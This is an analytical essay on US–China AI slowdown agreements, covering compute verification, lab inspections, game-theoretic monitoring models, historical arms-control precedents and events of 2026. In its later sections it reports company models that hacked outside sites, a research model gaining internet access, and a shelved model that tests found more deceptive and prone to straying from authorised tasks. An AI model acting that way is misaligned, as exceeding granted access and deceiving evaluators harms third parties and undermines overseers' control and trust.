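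Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers would help check compliance with almost any rule, including those that no device can monitor. Each country would also use its own intelligence agencies, since satellite images and electricity data might reveal an undeclared site. IFP wants American agencies to build up their monitoring of foreign compute without waiting for a deal, and the US-China dialogue to prepare joint measures.

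Few of the devices are ready to withstand a determined government. Scher and Thiergart expected the vast majority of the methods they studied to need years of research. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that the technology for Plan A is one to two years away, and says he has recommended grants to organisations building it. Kokotajlo expects the hardware to cost single-digit billions of dollars, and 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his 80,000 Hours interview. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on inspection, reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

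*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security. Delaying that research by two years would hardly affect an agreement signed in 2029, but would matter a great deal if an AI takeoff began in 2027.

### Inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers proposes whole-lab inspection, which would require no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They would see internal messages, code, work logs and data on chip use, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the evidence exists, and inspectors could use AI systems to search it. They could also question employees and examine the data centres.

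This access would allow much more detailed rules than counting chips does. Inspectors could check whether the jobs that used the most compute were research into stronger AI. They could limit how long AI agents worked without supervision, or block the release of a model whose later training had made it much more capable.

Scher and Thiergart agree that physical access can often replace missing technology, and AI Frontiers expects the two countries to develop better devices in the years that inspections would give them. The main difficulty is whether governments would tolerate that much access. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also endanger a country's security.

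AI Frontiers answers that companies have few secrets to lose, because much of what they know already leaks out through publication, hiring and theft. But a thief usually gets only part of a company's knowledge and risks discovery, while an inspector could lawfully read nearly everything. The United States would lose more than China because it is ahead. The loss would matter little while both sides complied, but if the deal collapsed, China would resume with American methods and need much less time to catch up. Inspectors would also learn where a rival's systems were weakest, which would help anyone planning sabotage.

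How much secret information inspectors would expose depends on the agreement. Under Plan A, most research on training would be published anyway, so inspections would add little to what China learned. But they would defeat much of the purpose of a pause meant to preserve the American lead. A government might still accept the loss of secrets if it expected a race to end in catastrophe.

Inspectors at known companies cannot see a secret laboratory elsewhere. AI Frontiers proposes looking for one by comparing chipmakers' sales with the chips in declared projects, so even this low-tech plan depends on an accurate count of chips.

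### The chips that stay hidden

Plan A estimates that a count would find at least 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records lead to most of the others. China could still hide the remaining 1.5% and use them for a covert project, but Plan A calculates that this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project gives it less than a 10% chance of victory, because it would have to both stay hidden and advance fast enough.

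The estimate depends mainly on how little compute the project would have. In the scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while about 100 million are used for AI research worldwide at the start of 2029. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute. A project with one two-hundredth of the chips would therefore move at about 7% of the speed of a single project that had all of them. A takeoff that took the larger project eighteen months would take the smaller one about 21 years. The smaller project could go faster by using the research that Plan A makes public or by stealing the rest.

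*Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty, and members of the team behind it had different intuitions about covert projects. A reader of the team's blog objected that China might gain from cheating even if its covert project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. But the deal would also slow China's main programme, so China would gain only if the United States had more to lose from slowing down.

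Friedman doubts that any such deal could work without trust, since both governments would have to rely on the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. Some trust is unavoidable, but overlapping checks reduce the damage when one of them fails. For example, to go unnoticed, a false declaration would also have to match the chipmakers' sales records.

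Counting chips will become less useful as technology improves. Alexander expects that once a university department's hardware can train a dangerous AI, any deal will have to depend on trust.

### How much monitoring a deal needs

Discovering a violation helps only if the other country can still respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how much monitoring would deter a breakout, in which one country secretly resumes development while the other still holds back.

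In Gan's example, each government compares four outcomes: a joint pause, worth 2.5; a successful breakout, worth 3.2; a race, worth 1.0; and waiting while the other breaks out, worth 0.6. Without monitoring, these values create a prisoner's dilemma. They combine the chance of survival, a share of control over the future, and the cost of development. A joint pause carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a race 40%.

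Monitoring makes cheating less attractive. If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheating country's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. Once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, no more than keeping the deal.

The response window is the time a country has to discover a breakout and respond before losing its position. For a breakout by the follower, Gan sets the window equal to the catch-up time, which is twelve months at the start of the pause. Monitoring that takes 31 months on average to discover a breakout has a 32% chance of discovering it within twelve. A shorter window requires more monitoring, and each country will accept a loss of at most 1.5 from monitoring, the difference between its payoffs from a joint pause and a race. With the losses from monitoring assumed in the example, the deal is worth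 keeping only while the window is at least 6.9 months.

The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips, even though neither trains stronger models. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that broke out later would have more chips to close the same gap.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Average time to discovery needed to deter a breakout, in months | Value of the deal after paying for monitoring |
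|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

The deal's value falls below that of a race (1.0) at month 18.9. After that, each government would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter the other. The date varies widely with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the deal holds |
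|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has 27% of the leader's research speed, not 13% | 8.0 |
| Follower has 42% of the leader's research speed | 2.5 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and therefore more valuable, without making either country's AI more capable. The figure for cheaper monitoring reflects the pause's planned length of 36 months, because a follower that broke out after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

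The last two rows may be the most realistic, since with a tenfold American advantage in compute, China would do research at about 32% of the leader's speed. At the monitoring cost in the example, a deal with such a follower would hold for 2.5 to 8 months. At half that cost, it would hold for more than a year.

Like Gan's other figures, these dates are illustrative. The more reliable result is that the time to respond can run out even if the capability gap stays the same. Plan A's final pause is meant to last five years, much longer than any deal in the table.

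The game also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower breaks out at the start of the pause and overtakes the waiting leader. The leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still finishes the takeoff first, less than four months later. The follower would therefore have gained nothing by breaking out if only finishing first mattered.

Monitoring that deters a rational government gives limited protection against a reckless one. With the cheapest monitoring that is enough for deterrence, a country that broke out of the agreement anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what each country gains from the deal.

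The threat to restart also has to be credible. Gan ran the game again with the much higher risks from the takeoff model, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At those odds, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout at first. After about six months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to be credible, and the deal holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Strong fear of superintelligence, which gives governments a reason to make a deal, can therefore also weaken the threat that keeps the deal in place.

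### A collapse after years of growth

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a collapse of Plan A could be worse than never having made a deal, because the number of chips keeps growing for a decade. The plan pauses software progress from about 2030, but total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

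New methods would also accumulate. A country that broke the deal could immediately use all the published algorithms that the Consortium had forbidden as too dangerous.

A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* disputes the arithmetic, because a week-long experiment still takes a week however many chips are available. Under Gan's square-root rule, a hundred times as much compute would make research only ten times as fast, shortening a year's work to about five weeks. That would still leave very little time to negotiate a new pause.

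Whether the danger of collapse outweighs the benefit of a deal depends on the risk without one. Suppose that a deal that holds carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and one that collapses carries 90%. If the risk without a deal is 50%, the deal is worth making only if its chance of collapse is below about 43%. If the risk without a deal is 80%, that threshold rises to about 86%. Forethought likewise thinks the objection matters little to people who expect the present course to end in extinction. It matters much more to those who think a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an intelligence explosion.

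Mowshowitz notes that Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a provision for the countries to destroy or disable each other's new data centres. A country that broke the deal would lose the compute that made breaking it attractive.

Forethought doubts that the threat would work in time. If an explosion takes only days, it might be over before anyone discovers it. The country responsible could also copy its new models elsewhere, disable the switches or send troops to defend its data centres.

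It is also unclear whether either government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation would discourage China from destroying American data centres, just as it prevents a nuclear attack, because the United States would then destroy China's. To prevent quick rebuilding, the attacks would also have to include chip factories and the new robot industry, which by then would be most of the physical economy. Such an exchange would also leave China further behind. In 2040 it would have about half as much compute as the United States, but only about a tenth as much once both had lost everything except their stored chips.

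*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the only evidence of a violation might be the judgement of experts who often disagree. That might also make leaders hesitate. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but it would make false alarms more dangerous and would conflict with the agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions.

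A government will carry out a threat to restart a race only if it does not fear the race too much, and a threat to destroy most of its own economy only if it fears superintelligence a great deal.

### Stopping the growth of compute

An agreement could instead limit the number of chips. Forethought leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories at first, while AI improves slowly through better software. If methods stayed the same, the catch-up time Gan describes would stop falling, because it falls only when the follower's research capacity grows. A breakout in the fifth year would then take as long to succeed as one on the first day. If the agreement collapsed, that would not release a vast new supply of compute.

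But methods would change under this proposal. A covert project can copy a new method much more easily than it can build a new data centre, so software progress helps cheats more than hardware progress does. This is one of the main reasons Plan A favours adding chips. With plenty of compute, developers can also use large models that reason in readable text, instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow.

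Hidden chips also matter more when everyone else has few chips. A covert stock of 500,000 would be a tiny share of the 200 million in the scenario, but it could be a serious advantage in a world that had dismantled most of its data centres. The MIRI draft would also limit training runs and ban much of the research, so a covert project would have less to copy. But inspectors would then have to police research, which is much harder to track than chips.

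Forethought's best argument for starting with a cap is that governments could change course later. If monitoring worked well, they could lift the cap and build more data centres, though this would take time. If they built the data centres first and monitoring then proved unreliable, they would have to demolish some of the most valuable property in the world. Governments might find a cap easier to keep but harder to accept, because it would give up much of the economic growth that Plan A offers its members.

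### How an agreement would end

An agreement might end because AI had become safe to develop or because a member left early. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mainly set rules for leaving. START, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, had a term of 15 years, and either side could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. New START, a later treaty, required only three months' notice. Russia suspended its participation in New START before the treaty expired. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

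Most supporters of an AI agreement want development to resume eventually, so its members would have to decide when to raise the limits. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before AI is safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the progress of safety research, though governments might not accept its verdict. Members could also wait for a long period without AI accidents, but that would be weak evidence that more capable systems are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

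Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse.

Five years would be too long to keep the monitoring rules fixed. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls below six months within two years, so monitoring that was adequate at the signing would no longer be enough. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or setting an earlier date for restarting. An advantage of a fixed date is that a country gains little by breaking out shortly before it, because the other country is about to resume anyway.

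Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest-built frontier data centre has taken so far. The clause is mainly for cases where a country outside the agreement begins to catch up. If no such country existed, Finke would leave the clause out, but a government with no lawful way to leave might be more likely to cheat.

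## Whether others follow when one side holds back

A country that slows its AI companies first may give up its lead for nothing, or it may prompt its rival to slow down too. If the rival followed, the two could gain much of what a treaty offers without negotiating one. Governments have gone first in halting nuclear tests, giving up biological weapons and restricting ozone-destroying gases. Some rivals followed within weeks and others took years, while the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and secretly broke it.

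### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The United States was about to begin dozens of tests in the Pacific and went ahead with them. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. The Soviet Union started testing again at the end of September and stopped after two final tests in the first days of November, seven months after its announcement.

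This moratorium had no treaty and no inspectors, yet the three countries kept it for almost 34 months. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 further tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever. That many tests take more than a few days to organise, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed testing underground within two weeks, but did not begin a large series of tests in the atmosphere until April 1962.

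During a pause in nuclear testing, other countries could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere, but not the preparations for one. An AI pause has the same weakness, because a government could comply with it while preparing data and chips for when the pause ended.

President Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963. He announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and that talks would open in Moscow. On 2 July the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, eight weeks after Kennedy's speech. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni described the suspension as one of several small steps that the two sides matched that year.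 The Soviet Union, for example, also stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts.

Kennedy's offer worked quickly partly because neither country had to give up much. Both had just completed very large test series, and both could continue testing underground. The governments had also been negotiating for almost five years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the previous autumn. The talks had stalled over how many inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed that problem. Kennedy's suspension probably broke a deadlock between governments that already wanted a treaty.

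The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the development of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after signing it than before. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. The Soviet Union had been insisting that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, but it dropped this demand in March 1971. In April 1972 the two countries and many others signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

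The Soviet Union never stopped developing biological weapons. Within about two years of signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that hid a much larger weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

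American restraint on biological weapons helped produce a treaty but did not change what the Soviet Union did. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that many Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspectors, the United States could not prove that it had stopped.

The United States lost little by being deceived about germ weapons, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers considered germ weapons unreliable and feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make them. A country that stopped AI development while its rival secretly continued would be giving up something far more valuable to it than germ weapons were to the United States.

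### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden soon adopted similar bans. The European Community, whose chemical companies doubted the science, agreed in 1980 only to cut CFC use in sprays by 30% from its 1976 level and to add no new production capacity.

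World CFC production fell for a few years and then rose again as other uses grew. In September 1987, nine years after the American ban took effect, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed its members to halving CFC production and consumption. By then British scientists had found the ozone hole over Antarctica, and DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits.

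The American ban on CFC sprays had some influence on the Montreal Protocol, though probably less than the ozone hole did. American companies had already given up the sprays, so they wanted their European competitors to accept limits too. If the United States required its AI companies to slow down, they could likewise have a reason to lobby for an agreement with China. They might instead lobby to repeal the rule, which would be easier if AI had caused no damage as visible as the ozone hole.

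To discourage countries from staying out, the protocol also had members restrict trade in CFCs with non-members. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China joined in 1991. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount of one CFC in the air was falling more slowly than it should have, and others traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards. Every country can check on the others by measuring the air, without entering their factories.

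### Technologies that countries left alone

Restraint can also spread without one party copying another. Editing the genes of a human embryo would also change the child's descendants. No worldwide treaty forbids it, though a 1997 European convention binds the states that have joined it. Chinese researchers reported the first edited human embryos in 2015 but did not implant them. That December, the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with such an embryo until the method was safe and had broad public support.

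He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, ignored calls for restraint and announced the birth of gene-edited twin girls in 2018. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies using gene-edited embryos and that they had found none that expressly permitted them. The restraint is not secure, since an American start-up called Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study embryo editing.

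In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argues that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing down too quickly. She points out that, without explicitly coordinating, countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive. Her other examples include human cloning and geoengineering. She concludes that societies often decline to develop valuable technologies, and that people who consider AI unstoppable should explain why it is different.

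The essay is good evidence that not every profitable technology gets built, but weaker evidence that one country's restraint causes another's. Most governments banned edited babies because their own citizens and doctors objected, not because a rival had gone first. In the game-theoretic models' terms, each preferred to hold back regardless of what the others did. A government could also wait without much fear of falling behind, because an edited child would take about twenty years to grow up.

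AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has studied cases in which someone had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back, which it calls technological temptations. The cases include nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Nuclear power shows that one country's restraint can have little effect on another that needs the technology. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, but France kept building them until they supplied about 70% of its electricity.

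### How AI differs

| First move | What others did | Time until they acted | How others could discover a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test suspension, March 1958 | The US and Britain stopped; the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 | 7 months | Fallout and shock waves |
| Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric tests, June 1963 | The Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty with the US | 8 weeks | Fallout and shock waves |
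| US renunciation of biological weapons, November 1969 | The Soviet Union signed a convention and broke it | 28 months to signature | Accidents and defectors |
| US ban on CFC sprays, 1978 | A few countries copied it; the Montreal Protocol followed | 9 years to the protocol | Measurements of the air |
| Scientists' call not to start pregnancies with edited embryos, 2015 | Most countries with rules on it prohibit it | No clear sequence | Announcements and births |

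In the successful cases, the country that moved first gave up something it could do without. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell substitutes. Frontier AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that about 40% of the value of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. Even a modest slowdown would therefore meet much stronger opposition than the spray-can ban did.

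Both governments also believe that AI will decide their relative power. Sarah Kreps told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their emphasis on AI's value for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. In this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons than germ weapons, and the nuclear powers gave up only the kind of testing they could replace.

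AI development is easier to hide than a nuclear test in the atmosphere but harder to hide than a germ laboratory. Satellites can detect a large data centre, but not what its chips are doing. A government that wanted its restraint to influence a rival would have to allow enough inspection of its data centres to prove that restraint. Otherwise the rival might assume a trick, as Soviet officials did in the 1970s.

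Time may be the hardest constraint. In Gan's example, the leader stops with a six-month lead. About 4.4 months of it would be left after eight weeks, the time Kennedy waited for a treaty, and about 1.4 months after seven months, the delay in 1958. A response that took 28 months would come more than a year after China had overtaken the United States. Restraint on AI can therefore persuade a rival in time only if the rival already partly wants to slow down, or if the leader slows without stopping.

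### What the companies' employees asked for

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison counted 1,324 in early August. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

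The signatories wanted Washington to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, say what the tools should be, or name a level of capability that should trigger their use. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories. He said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party holding every company to the same rules, and did not want a pause.

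The letter is therefore good evidence that many people at competing companies would accept a joint slowdown, but it is no evidence that any of them would go first. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter's argument is that no single company or country can slow things down alone. Signing it did not set any company back in the race. The letter may still have helped, because a company is more likely to hold back if it knows that its competitors' senior scientists share its fears.

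On 4 September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI published a letter calling on all the frontier companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The companies could do this without action by the US or Chinese government, although an agreement among themselves to limit progress might raise problems under competition law.

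### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI held back several times in 2026, each time after problems with its own models. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training. Anthropic also paused training, and disclosed in July that its internal models had hacked outside sites too. Both companies largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

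On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, as Axios reported at the time in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The company stopped a longer list of activities on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

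OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

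There is no public evidence that a competitor slowed down because OpenAI had. The closest case was in September, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down and Altman cut back OpenAI's development. ABC News quotes Altman as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But both companies had recently lost control of a model, so each had its own reason to be careful and might have held back about as much without knowing what the other was doing.

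Chinese companies had less reason to respond. OpenAI did not offer its pauses as part of a deal, and they all ended before a competitor could have negotiated one. Moonshot had an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the rankings by November.

The pauses were also too short to show up in measurements of progress. Epoch AI's index of the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so a two-week stop would reduce that gain by about half a point even if it halted all of a company's work, and OpenAI's eleven days in September would reduce it by about 0.4 points. Both amounts are smaller than the random variation between models. The pauses do show that a leading company can stop its most important training runs and restart them without collapsing, which weakens the claim that competition makes any pause impossible.

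### Each government waits for the other

Before the two governments discussed AI in September, each said the other would have to act. On 8 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side, rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had already set out two principles for the talks: the two sides should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first prove that its rules bind its own companies.

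If CCTV's post reflects the Chinese government's view, American restraint could remove an obstacle to talks. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already met much of the condition, but it warns against reading too much into a single post. In the summer the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks and made OpenAI limit the release of another, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. However, the federal restrictions were mainly intended to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, and they delayed the use of finished models more than the development of new ones.

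The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders fear an American company losing control of its AI more than they fear a Chinese one doing so. That would give Beijing a strong interest in American restraint, but not in itself a reason to restrain companies it believes it already controls. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thinks Beijing is similarly divided over AI agents. It worries that they could attack Chinese networks but also hopes to use them to leap ahead, so it will probably write rules and speed up development at the same time.

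A willingness to talk can also look like weakness. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators interpreted the American request for AI talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race. They might interpret an American slowdown the same way unless the US government made clear what it wanted in return and what it would do if China refused.

### What the talks produced

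The two presidents discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May but announced nothing of substance. Their governments held the first formal dialogue on AI in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh among the results of the visit. The two sides would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and would open a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describes both steps in almost the same words, except that it uses the term "super intelligence".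 The White House announced that both countries had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese text uses only "AI".

Neither text mentions the pace of development, a limit on training, or inspections. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. She quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The channel could still be useful if an AI system escaped and attacked Chinese networks from an American data centre, because a quick call might stop Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. That would reduce the danger of war over an accident without making the accident itself less likely.

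Little has been published about the exchange due in November. Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The article does not mention the dialogue, the testing of models or any new agreement on AI.

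Trump went a little further in an interview with NBC. He said he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations that tried to control or suppress the technology.

The most definite result was the understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, though only the American side has described it in any detail. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said it meant that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement, and that it would not affect their competition. He is probably right about the competition, since a country can keep this promise while developing AI as fast as it likes. The promise would also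 be very hard to check, because an outsider cannot see whether a person or a program chose a target.

### Restrictions on both sides

While the two governments talked, each tightened its controls on technology. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

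China's commerce ministry said its draft controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, but they would not slow AI development inside China. A Chinese company could train the world's most capable model and still comply fully. The controls might slow other countries a little if they kept Chinese methods in China, and they would give Beijing something to trade for American chips. They are closer to the American policy of denial than to a slowdown.

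On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed". If the new rules work, they will close one of the largest gaps in the American controls.

Neither government has publicly said its move was a response to the other's, and both had already been considering tighter controls for other reasons. Still, in the autumn of 2026 the two countries matched each other's restrictions on technology more closely than they matched any effort to hold back its development.

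### Why 2026 was not a real test

Kennedy committed the US government to a suspension that other governments could verify and that would last only as long as they held back too. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were one company's decisions, which outsiders could not check, and they ended when the company had fixed its own problem. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of the same year was conditional but did not stop anything. The Trump administration has refused to slow down at all, and China has had no American offer to accept or reject.

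The record therefore doesn't support Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause, which nobody has tested, or the hope that China would follow an American slowdown. So far, the companies have responded more to accidents than to one another's example. The two governments can agree within a few months on steps that require them to give up almost nothing. That doesn't show they would accept larger sacrifices, and the agreements of 1963 and 1972 suggest that small concessions can come first without leading to large ones.

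Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. It would be a small advance if they agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident. The first real test of whether China would reciprocate would come if the United States limited its own frontier training and invited China to verify the limit and match it.

A partial slowdown would be a better test of whether China follows than a complete stop. In Gan's example, a leader that slows to half speed keeps a lead of about two months indefinitely, so it could wait years for others to respond, as the United States did after it banned CFC sprays. But the result would be harder to interpret, because Chinese companies would slow down anyway once they had less to copy. To tell whether China had chosen restraint, analysts would have to look at how its companies used their own chips, such as whether they moved them from training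 to serving customers.

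## How the scenarios compare and which assumptions decide the answer

No government has yet tried a serious slowdown, so much of the debate relies on stories and models. In some, the United States safely slows down alone, while in others it needs a treaty. The results differ mainly because of different assumptions about the American lead, the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment (giving AI the goals its developers intend).

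### Forecasts, recommendations and models

A scenario follows one path through the future in enough detail for readers to question each step. Some are forecasts, such as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which aimed for predictive accuracy and drew on about 25 war games and comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2040* looks similar, but the AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation that is plausible enough to aim for. If events turn out differently, that would count against *AI 2027* but not against *AI 2040*, which fails only if its plan would not work or nobody could carry it out.

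Other scenarios explore a range of possibilities. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, combines six major uncertainties into five stories that officials can use to test policies. It leaves out British government action because that is what the officials are testing. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, from a European think tank, varies how fast AI advances and how many developers control it. In one of its stories, AI disappoints investors, who stop funding huge training facilities.

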